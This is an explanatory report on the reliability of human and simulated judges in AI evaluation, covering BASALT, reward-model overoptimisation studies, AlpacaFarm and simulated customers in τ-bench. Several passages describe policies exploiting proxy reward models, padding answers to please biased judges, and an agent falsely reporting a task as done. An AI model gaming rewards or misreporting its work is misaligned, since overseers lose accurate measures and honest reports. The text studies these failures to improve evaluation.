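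A single rating can hide real disagreement. Suppose three judges compare three agents on the waterfall task, and each judge cares most about a different quality:

| What the judge cares about most | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The waterfall itself | A | B | C |
| The location | B | C | A |
| The picture | C | A | B |

Suppose two of three judges prefer agent A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. TrueSkill would give all three agents roughly equal ratings, just as it would if every judge had called every pair a draw. Equal ratings therefore don't show whether the judges have clear but conflicting ideas of success or see no difference between the agents.

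TrueSkill was designed for games whose rules determine the winner, so it treats unexpected results as variation in the players' performance. When people choose the winner, that variation also includes differences between judges. Low uncertainty then means that more judging of the same kind would give a similar average, but the judges may still disagree with each other.

The organisers published how often judges answered "draw", but not how often two judges agreed about the same pair. Draws made up 80% of answers in 2021. In 2022, they made up 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls, and 44% each for pens and houses. Milani and colleagues see the fall as a sign that the judging had become more informative, but they acknowledge that the switch from contractors to Mechanical Turk workers may have caused it. A draw can mean that both players did well, that both did nothing, or that each was better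 in a different way.

The 2022 comparisons provide little evidence of whether judges agreed. With 17 entries and ten test worlds, each task had 1,360 possible pairs of recordings, but judges made only 682 to 914 comparisons per task, so most pairs probably had one judge or none. In the Walker study, 50 people judged each pair. The BASALT organisers spread their budget over many pairs, which helps rank agents but doesn't show much about whether people agree on what the task means. Showing even 100 of the pairs to ten judges each would have measured agreement directly and cost about $4,900.

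Shah and colleagues expected judges to miss things that matter or give too much weight to things that don't. They didn't consider this a major problem for the competition, because "participants should be optimizing for how the raters will judge their agents". Success therefore means getting the judges' approval based on a recording, rather than their informed approval. For example, a pen with a small gap may look finished if no animal walks out before the video ends. Shah and colleagues add that in real applications it would be important to check that judgments match real-world value.

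### BASALT after the competitions

With *BEDD*, the organisers turned BASALT into a permanent benchmark in 2023. Researchers can train an agent on the published demonstrations, record it in the same test worlds, and have people compare it with the 17 existing entries without repeating the earlier comparisons. Milani and colleagues report that no agent had reached human level by then. They also warn that publishing everything may lead researchers to fit their methods too closely to these four tasks, giving a false impression of progress.

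They also proposed automating the judging with a model trained on the human comparisons to predict which of two agents people would prefer. Developers could then test changes quickly and cheaply. But such a model is a reward model, so it would bring back many of the problems BASALT was meant to remove. The researcher with ten demonstrations could again train eleven agents and keep whatever raised the score, and a team could train its agent directly on the judge's output.

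An automated judge trained on the published comparisons might also learn only to check whether a waterfall exists. That check could predict most of the verdicts, because almost all the comparisons involve agents that fail in obvious ways. The judge might then be poor at comparing two agents that both make waterfalls, where the view matters more. Predicting held-out comparisons correctly wouldn't rule this out, as the spinning Reacher arm showed.

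Milani and colleagues guard against part of this problem by requiring people to do the final evaluation, so an agent that exploits the automated judge would also have to impress human judges. Their other suggestion, a task with a written reward for crafting a diamond shovel, also lets developers test changes quickly. It can test whether an agent can follow a long sequence of steps, but it has no subjective goal like taking a scenic picture.

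## Language-model experiments in which a model supplies the preferences

Nobody has a formula for a good chatbot answer. People can compare two answers, but some research questions need hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Many researchers therefore train a large reward model on human comparisons once, then use it in place of people in later experiments. BASALT's organisers proposed an automated judge of this kind but kept people for the final evaluation. In many language-model experiments, the reward model also supplies the final score.

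### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied cases where a policy's learned reward keeps rising while the policy gets worse at what the reward was supposed to represent. This happened with the 2018 Atari agents when they found loopholes in frozen reward models. To track the effect in a chatbot, people would have to judge its answers at many points in many training runs, which the researchers considered too expensive. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

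1. A language model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scores both answers, and the one with the higher score always counts as preferred. The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons this way.
3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from 90% of these comparisons. The other 10% are for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. The researchers optimise the language model's answers for the proxy's score.
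5. The gold model scores the optimised answers.

In the terms used for control tasks, the gold model is an oracle and its score is the benchmark reward. However, this reward is a learned approximation of what people chose, rather than a function someone wrote.

The researchers optimised either by reinforcement learning, as in the 2017 loop, or by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling involves no further training. The language model generates n answers, and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected.

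### The rise and fall of the gold score

With both methods, the proxy's score and the gold score rise together at first. Then the gold score levels off and falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The fitted formulas are

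$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α and β take different values for each method. The α term represents the initial gain, and β determines how quickly the errors of the proxy cancel it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling:

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
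| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Someone who saw only the proxy's score would choose from 60,000 answers and end up with worse ones than someone who stopped at ten.

Gao and colleagues chose the real formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The spinning Reacher arm had the same kind of problem.

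The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the researchers allow. If $K$ is the smaller term, extra comparisons are wasted. If $\ln M$ is smaller, further optimisation brings no gain and risks exploiting the proxy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

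### What the gold score can't detect

These experiments measure the gap between a learned reward and the gold model that supplies its labels. That gap is hard to study with people, and the results are useful to anyone deciding when to stop training. But the experiments don't measure the gap between the gold model and people. If the gold model overrates long answers, its labels favour them, the proxy learns to reward them, the policy pads its answers, and the gold model gives the padded answers a high score. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. As an example of the error their experiments miss, they give the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

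They also warn that different reward models may make similar mistakes. All of theirs used the GPT-3 architecture. If a proxy can imitate another GPT-3 model more easily than it can imitate a person, over-optimisation would begin sooner with human labels than the experiments suggest.

The choice of gold model may even determine which method scores best. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes to label the better story. The gold model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges on its choices. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while "answer-only" judges gave just the verdict. The thinking judges predicted the gold model's choices more accurately at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policies that learned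 from answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold model.

This suggests that a more accurate judge can be a worse teacher. But the gold model was also answer-only, and the researchers had trained it by the same method as the answer-only judges. Those judges may share its biases on the new kinds of story that a policy writes, and a policy that learned those biases would get high scores from the gold model. Raychev and colleagues say that their ranking depends on this learned reference. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

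### One simulator that teaches and assesses

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, studied how to choose which pairs of answers to show people. They simulated people's choices with a reward model based on Google's Gemini Pro and trained on public human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The learner used the much smaller Gemini Nano. For each prompt, Nano wrote 100 answers, and an exploration algorithm selected two. The reward model scored both and picked one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

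The best algorithm, double Thompson sampling, keeps ten reward models whose scores can differ when there is little data. It picks one of the ten at random and takes the answer that model scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different second answer. Both answers therefore have a real chance of being the best. It needed about 3,000 comparisons to match what randomly chosen pairs achieved with 30,000.

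The researchers used the same simulator to assess the result. For each of 2,048 new prompts, they calculated the probability that it would prefer the learner's answer to an ordinary answer from Nano. They averaged these probabilities to get the win rate.

The experiment fairly tests which algorithm learns the simulator's preferences fastest, but the win rate doesn't measure whether people would like the resulting answers. As in B-Pref, the result also doesn't account for the extra time people might need to judge the pairs that the algorithm selects.

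In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) kept the design but used a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, their algorithm matched a standard method trained on 200,000. They project that with a million choices it would match the standard method trained on a billion. They argue that using a simulator much larger than the learner makes the results more likely to carry over to people, whose choices may also be more complex than the learner can model. This argument addresses how complex the simulated preferences are, but not whether they are the right ones.

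### What 75% agreement means

The 2024 simulator predicted 75.5% of held-out human choices about helpfulness and 74.8% of those about harmlessness. Some of the mismatches may reflect disagreement among people rather than errors by the simulator, because even a perfect model of the majority will fail to match some labels when people disagree about a pair.

Suppose the same share of people holds the majority view on every pair, and each pair has a label from one person chosen at random. Very different simulators could then have the same accuracy:

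| People who share the majority view | How often the simulator picks the majority's choice | Match with individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 85% | 86% | 75% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% |

The simulator makes all the errors in the first row and none in the last. Telling these cases apart requires several people's answers to the same pair.

Dwaracherla and colleagues report that their simulator would give the same answer twice to the same question about 62% of the time. They interpret this variation mostly as differences between people. It could just as well reflect the model's own uncertainty, since a model that can't distinguish the correct medical answer from the wrong one will also assign probabilities near 50%, even if every doctor would choose the same answer.

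*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a gold model with 75.2% accuracy as "showing high correlation with human preferences". That accuracy is consistent with the description, but a model that gets a quarter of clear cases wrong could also reach it.

### AlpacaFarm's check against people

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case for simulation in *AlpacaFarm*. They trained chatbots with simulated feedback and judged them with simulated annotators, then repeated the process with crowdworkers in both roles to see whether the two processes would rank training methods in the same order.

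AlpacaFarm's simulated teacher was a pool of 13 annotators, made by giving different instructions and examples to several OpenAI models. During training, AlpacaFarm reversed 25% of the pool's answers at random. Without these reversals, the pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%).

The variation and noise affected the results. With human feedback, the chatbots improved and then got worse as optimisation continued. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern. A single GPT-4 annotator did not, even though it agreed with people about as often as the pool did. A researcher relying on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that optimisation could safely continue much longer. A simulator's rate of agreement with people on single pairs is therefore a poor guide to whether experiments with it will give the same results as experiments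 with people.

The simulated training labels cost $6 per thousand, compared with $300 for human ones. The rankings from the two processes had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Dubois and colleagues give the number of systems as 11, but several were existing models such as GPT-4, for which only the judge changed. Without those, the correlation was 0.94. These are the win rates against Davinci003, an OpenAI model, for the six systems that the researchers trained themselves and tested in both ways:

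| System | Simulated feedback and judges | Human feedback and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (training on the best of n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitation of 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitation of 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (training on the preferred answers) | 36.6% | 37.9% |

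Only the two imitation systems swapped places between the simulated and human rankings. They didn't learn from preferences, so the evidence about methods that do is limited to four systems that kept the same order. The researchers dropped two other methods before the human evaluation because they had done badly in simulation. The human evaluation could therefore have shown that the simulator overrated a method, but not that it underrated either of those two.

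### Why a preserved ranking is a weaker claim

As with simulated teachers in control tasks, simulated preferences can rank methods correctly even when the scores are wrong. In AlpacaFarm, PPO ranked first among the trained systems with both simulated and human preferences, so a researcher using the simulation to choose a method would have chosen correctly. But the simulated result was wrong about whether PPO beats Davinci003, since PPO lost to it with simulated preferences and beat it with human ones.

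A preserved ranking of methods also doesn't mean that the simulator trains good chatbots. Dubois and colleagues asked people to judge the PPO chatbot that had learned from the noisy simulated pool. All the PPO chatbots started from the system that had imitated 10,000 examples:

| Chatbot | Win rate with simulated judges | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.7% | 44% |
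| PPO with the simulated pool | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO with a single GPT-4 annotator | not reported | 50% |
| PPO with human feedback | not reported | 55% |

Training with the simulated pool improved the chatbot by ten points according to the simulated judges, but not at all according to people. If the researchers had used the pool for both training and assessment, as in the exploration experiments, they would have reported a clear success. They recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods and a single consistent annotator for training a chatbot that people will use.

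Even the human evaluations measure only whether crowdworkers approved of an answer when they read it. PPO made answers more than twice as long. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers, so comparing their judgments can't reveal this shared bias.

### Disagreement that isn't noise

AlpacaFarm imitates human variability partly by reversing simulated preferences at random, but real disagreement has more structure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. People disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in the other. More than three quarters of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. For instance, when asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one chatbot wrote 356 words and another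 wrote 53, and it isn't a mistake to prefer either answer.

When people disagreed about which of two answers was better, standard reward models still predicted almost as clear a winner as when everyone agreed, even when the researchers trained them on every individual answer instead of the majority's. Language models acting as judges also consistently picked a winner on these pairs. They penalised chatbots for asking what the user meant, although people were divided about whether that was the better response. A policy trained on such judgements learns to satisfy one group and ignore the other, and it would still get a high gold score if the same kind of model supplied the score.

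Models also fall further behind people where opinions differ. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares new labels with the original human ones. On uncontroversial pairs, models matched 75% of the original labels and people matched 81%. On potentially controversial pairs, models matched 63% and people 76%. With a model's help, people matched 87% on uncontroversial pairs and 77% on potentially controversial ones, the latter about the same as without help.

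Polling more models doesn't necessarily predict human preferences better. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, eight models chose between answer A, answer B and a tie. Their majority vote matched the human label only about half the time, and a small model trained on human preferences did better. The eight models agreed with each other on 73% of items, so their votes were only partly independent. More reasoning may not help either. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers became worse at predicting how people's opinions would divide.

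It also matters which people a model is supposed to match. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowdworkers with experts on the MultiPref pairs where each group was unanimous. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. All three model judges tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Yet both groups ranked the dataset's six chatbots in the same order.

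Jha shows that the ranking's stability depends on how far apart the chatbots are. Switching groups shifted each chatbot's win rate by about 2 points. With six chatbots spread over the same range, at least one would change places an estimated 28% of the time, compared with 86% with ten. AlpacaFarm compared only six systems, so its preserved ranking is weak evidence that rankings would hold on a crowded leaderboard.

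### Have newer models closed the gap?

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, make the best recent case that model annotators are as good as people. They took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models and a group of crowdworkers label 100 texts from each. The three researchers also labelled the texts themselves. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The models disagreed with one another mainly on texts that the researchers also disagreed about, so a disagreement between a model and a person may reflect an ambiguous text rather than a model error.

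*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about models' ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages. Earlier studies compared the model with the median of several people's ratings, but compared people with one another. A median is steadier than any one person's rating and so easier to match, which gave the models an advantage when they seemed to beat people on the most disputed items.

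He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other raters instead. On this fairer test, the best model from each of the three original studies did worse than people overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the earlier ones.

Some of the model's apparent advantage also came from how researchers select disputed items. If they pick items because the raters disagreed, those raters will look inconsistent, and anyone who played no part in the selection will look better. To check this, He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the model's place and used only the other raters' answers to select the items. On the code summaries, that rater showed the same apparent advantage over the others as GPT-4 had.

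The two studies differ partly because they asked for different kinds of judgment. The political science coders, human and artificial, followed a written codebook that defined each category, and agreement rose when Nakamura and colleagues clarified an unclear category. People asked for a preference must decide for themselves much of what a codebook would define. Models that apply a written definition as well as a doctoral student could still be poor substitutes for people asked which of two answers they prefer.

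## Simulated customers in tests of AI agents

A language model can replace a person for a whole conversation as well as for a choice between two finished answers. To test a customer-service agent that is itself a language model, developers have a second model, called the user simulator, play the customer. Afterwards, a program usually checks the company's records to decide whether the agent succeeded. But the user simulator controls what the agent finds out about the request, and when, so it can make the same task easier or harder.

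### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent can look up and change database records and has a written company policy to follow. Only the simulated customer, played by GPT-4 in the original version, is given a description of what the customer wants.

In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. In her instructions, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent has to identify her, find the order and notice that the policy allows only one return or exchange per order. It must then work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her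 both figures, and process the return.

The reward for a task is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information (here, "54.04" and "41.64"). If either is 0, the agent fails.

This check requires exactly one correct final database for each task, so Yao and colleagues wrote every relevant preference into the customer's instructions. If the instructions didn't state a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might pick a different card in each run, and an agent that did what the customer asked would sometimes fail. The team looked for such ambiguities by running each retail task more than 40 times and examining the tasks with few or no successes.

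τ-bench measures consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, its estimated pass^2 is $\binom{8}{2}/\binom{10}{2} = 28/45$, or 62%. In 2024, an agent based on GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. The simulated customer's messages also vary between attempts, so some of this inconsistency may come from the customer.

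### People in place of the simulated customer

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Participants ended each conversation when they thought the task was finished, then rated the agent in a survey. The researchers used another language model to screen out conversations in which people hadn't played the role properly.

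To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, they defined the User-Sim Index (USI), an average of six scores from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

$D_1$ to $D_4$ compare how often people and the simulator do certain things. If people do something at a rate $H$ and the simulator at a rate $M$, the score is $100 \times 2\min(M, H)/(M + H)$. For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 48. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people across five levels of task difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

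The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of participants with one another.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style ($D_1$) | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Sharing information ($D_2$) | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification ($D_3$) | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to problems ($D_4$) | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 |
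| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| USI | 92.7 | 76.0 |

About two thirds of the gap comes from style and survey ratings, and very little comes from the agent's success rates, so the overall index could mislead someone who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest USI of the 31 simulators, at 60.3, but its calibration error was 0.081, the same as people's.

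Zhou and colleagues describe four differences in behaviour:

- **Style.** Three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulators were also wordier and more uniformly polite.
- **Information.** Simulators packed more details into their messages. When the agent asked for identification, one participant replied "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later needed eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and needed three.
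- **Clarification.** GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people. UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, did so in only 3.0%, and sounded certain about ten times as often as people.
- **Reaction to problems.** People were more likely to blame the agent, while GPT-4o was more likely to suggest another approach (19.1% of messages, against 8.4% for people). The researchers counted phrases in all messages, not only those that followed a mistake, so these figures don't show how either reacts to a particular error.

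Telling a simulator to behave more like people didn't fix this. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Do simulated customers make agents look better?

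According to the study's abstract, simulators create an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success rates. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but less often with all four models trained specifically to simulate users or sound human. The results therefore support the claim for most general-purpose models, but not for simulators as a whole. A rate based on 495 human conversations also has a margin of error of about four points in each direction, so small differences could be due to chance.

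Zhou and colleagues attribute the four exceptions to poor instruction-following, citing those models' low USI scores. That explanation is weaker for one of them, CoSER-8B, which scored 67.2, higher than 13 of the 27 general-purpose models.

They think agents do better with simulators partly because simulators provide all the relevant information at the start. Jain and Sandhu (2026) provide some evidence against this in *UserProxyBench*. They tested a newer agent, GPT-5.5, with seven simulators on 375 tasks from an extended version of τ-bench, and used a language model to check whether each simulator followed its own instructions. The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. Conversations with this violation had a pass rate about four points lower on average, though the direction of the difference varied between simulators and types of task. Among successful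 conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call in those with early disclosure. Early disclosure seems to reduce the agent's work without doing much to raise its success rate.

Mistakes in role-play may also explain some of the lower success rate with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulator. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. A participant who misreads the instructions may ask for the wrong lamp, and an agent that correctly orders it will fail. Real customers can be vague or change their minds, but they have no instructions to misread. The screening by Zhou and colleagues should, however, have removed the worst cases.

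### What a single expected state hides

Participants' opinions of the agent had little connection with the reward. Zhou and colleagues found that people considered the task successful in 70.6% of conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with a reward of 1. If both figures count the survey answers in the same way, people considered the task successful in about 67% of conversations with a reward of 1, slightly less than for a reward of 0. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were almost identical in the two groups.

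The reward is sometimes too strict, because a customer may be happy with a solution that leaves the database in a different state from the expected one, such as a refund to another card. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant, Rufus, then gave language models those people's profiles and had the models repeat the tasks. The models usually matched people's decisions about whether to buy something, but only about 2% of the pairs of person and model chose the same product, so a check for one expected product would have failed nearly all of them. The instructions in τ-bench prevent this problem by settling almost every choice in advance, so the test can't measure how well an agent helps someone who hasn't decided.

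The reward can also hide differences between successful conversations. Some requests break company policy, so the agent should refuse them. The survey had a separate answer for this, "No due to a policy issue, which the agent clearly explained", and 81% of the conversations where people chose it had a reward of 1. These refusals therefore usually get the same reward as completed requests. If the right response is to change nothing, an agent that does nothing also passes, unless the task requires it to provide some information. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can also get a reward of 1 after returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy.

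But people's approval isn't a reliable replacement for the reward. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong one of two flights and reports that everything is done. The customer may be satisfied until the day of travel, while the database check finds the error immediately. The 70.6% figure probably includes both acceptable solutions that the reward rejected and mistakes that participants didn't notice. Zhou and colleagues asked for ratings straight after the conversation. Unlike Liang and colleagues with the television buyers, they didn't then show participants the final records and ask again, so their results don't distinguish these cases.

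Simulated customers' ratings can also differ from people's. When GPT-5.1 played the customer, it rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the scale, but was slightly less likely than people to rate the task as completed.

### One agent, different customers

Changing the simulator can change an agent's score as much as improving the agent would. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same agent, GPT-4o, on all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four simulators.

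| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

This problem persists with newer models. In Jain and Sandhu's experiments with GPT-5.5 as the agent, average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on retail tasks alone. Each simulator attempted each task only once, so chance accounts for some of the spread. In 24.4% of the conversations the agent passed, the simulated customer had broken at least one of its instructions. In one, the customer said it was turning off airplane mode on its phone but never issued the command.

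Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. They removed names and personality traits from the instructions. Each participant completed four tasks, and the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants.

That figure isn't comparable with those in the table, which cover all 115 tasks. The researchers chose the 18 tasks by running the benchmark five times with a simulated customer and taking three tasks at each possible success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. This selection makes the simulated average on these tasks exactly 50%, whatever the simulator is like.

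Comparisons between groups of people don't have this problem, because everyone's tasks came from the same set of 18. The researchers compared white participants who said they mostly used Standard American English with Black participants who mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Age | Standard American English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
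| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |

The overall difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The largest gap is the least certain, because the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences between countries weren't significant.

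The study shows that the agent served AAVE speakers worse than the other group of Americans, but not that dialect was the reason. The groups also differed by race, and the researchers didn't test whether messages with features of AAVE were more likely to cause errors. One clue to the reason is that the agent more often took the right action but got details wrong, such as the item, when serving AAVE speakers (39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2% for the other group).

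A benchmark with one simulated customer can't reveal such a gap, because it gives a single success rate for everyone. Giving the simulator an identity may not help much. Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was, for example, Ramesh from Mumbai, but saw no obvious change in its language. By their measure, the simulated results moved closer to the real ones for Indian participants, moved further away for Kenyans, and hardly changed for Nigerians.

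### Are hard tasks easier with people?

Seshadri and colleagues also concluded that simulation understates an agent's success on the hardest tasks and overstates it on moderately difficult ones. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the three tasks where it never succeeded with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on the three tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

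Part of this pattern could arise by chance. If the agent would succeed at a task 20% of the time in the long run, it has a $0.8^5$, or 33%, chance of failing five times in a row, so the agent was just unlucky on some tasks with a score of 0%. In another five runs with the same simulator, the average score on those tasks would rise, since it can't fall below zero, an effect called regression to the mean.

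The researchers used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates that they compared with people's. Fresh runs would show how much of the pattern this reuse explains.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. If tasks' long-run success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a task with $k$ successes in five runs has an expected long-run rate of

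$$\frac{k + 1}{7}$$

Tasks with no successes would then average about 14% in fresh simulated runs, which accounts for nearly half of the rise to 30.8%. The effect is smaller if most tasks are either very easy or nearly impossible for the agent.

This explanation fits the result for moderate tasks less well. The formula predicts 57% for tasks with three successes, well above the 39.0% observed with people. Regression to the mean might even have raised the score, since the agent averaged about 68% over all retail tasks. The evidence that simulation overstated success on the moderate tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it understated success on the hard ones, but each result depends on only three tasks.

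The same problem affects a follow-up in which the researchers told the simulator to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks. Eleven tasks moved to a different difficulty level, but under the same assumption of evenly spread success rates, about eleven would be expected to move even with the same prompt. The researchers interpret the moves as a sign that small changes to the prompt matter. A second set of runs with the original prompt would have shown whether politeness made any difference.

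Zhou and colleagues had a better way to sort tasks by difficulty. They averaged the agent's success on each task over all 31 simulators, so a few unlucky runs with one simulator had little effect on the task's difficulty level.

### Tests with newer models

Both of these human studies used agents that are now old, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the ranking of five simulators stayed largely the same, but they didn't collect new human conversations. Later work in 2026 updates only parts of the comparison.

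In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused 483 of the human conversations with GPT-5.2 and tested newer simulators against them. The agent succeeded in 61% of these conversations. The simulated success rate differed from this by 9 percentage points when GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer and by 21 when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did. Instructions that made simulators sound more human didn't reliably reduce the gap. The Persona Policies method made Gemini's messages look the most human by one measure but increased its gap to 34 points.

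In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), who developed Persona Policies, tested whether it was useful for training. They trained one version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model, on conversations with ordinary simulated customers, and another on a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first version succeeded 29.5% of the time by the benchmark's measure, and the second 36.4%. With so few chats, a difference this small could be due to chance, although the advantage was larger when they compared the two versions task by task. People thought their tasks were complete far more often, 56.0% of the time with the first version and 62.6% with the second. The disagreement between customers and the reward therefore also appears with a newer agent.

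Researchers sometimes test a training simulator only with other simulators. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a purpose-built simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the customer, whichever of nine other models played the customer in the test. The benefit wasn't limited to one test simulator, but all nine could share habits that real customers don't have.

Measures of a simulator's realism can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that devised the USI, damaged a simulator in ten ways, such as making it accept broken work, pursue a different goal or favour one agent. The conversations came from tasks in which people and agents create things such as apps and documents. The behavioural part of the USI detected none of the ten faults, and three other sets of measures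 detected five or six each. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed it with these gaps in mind.

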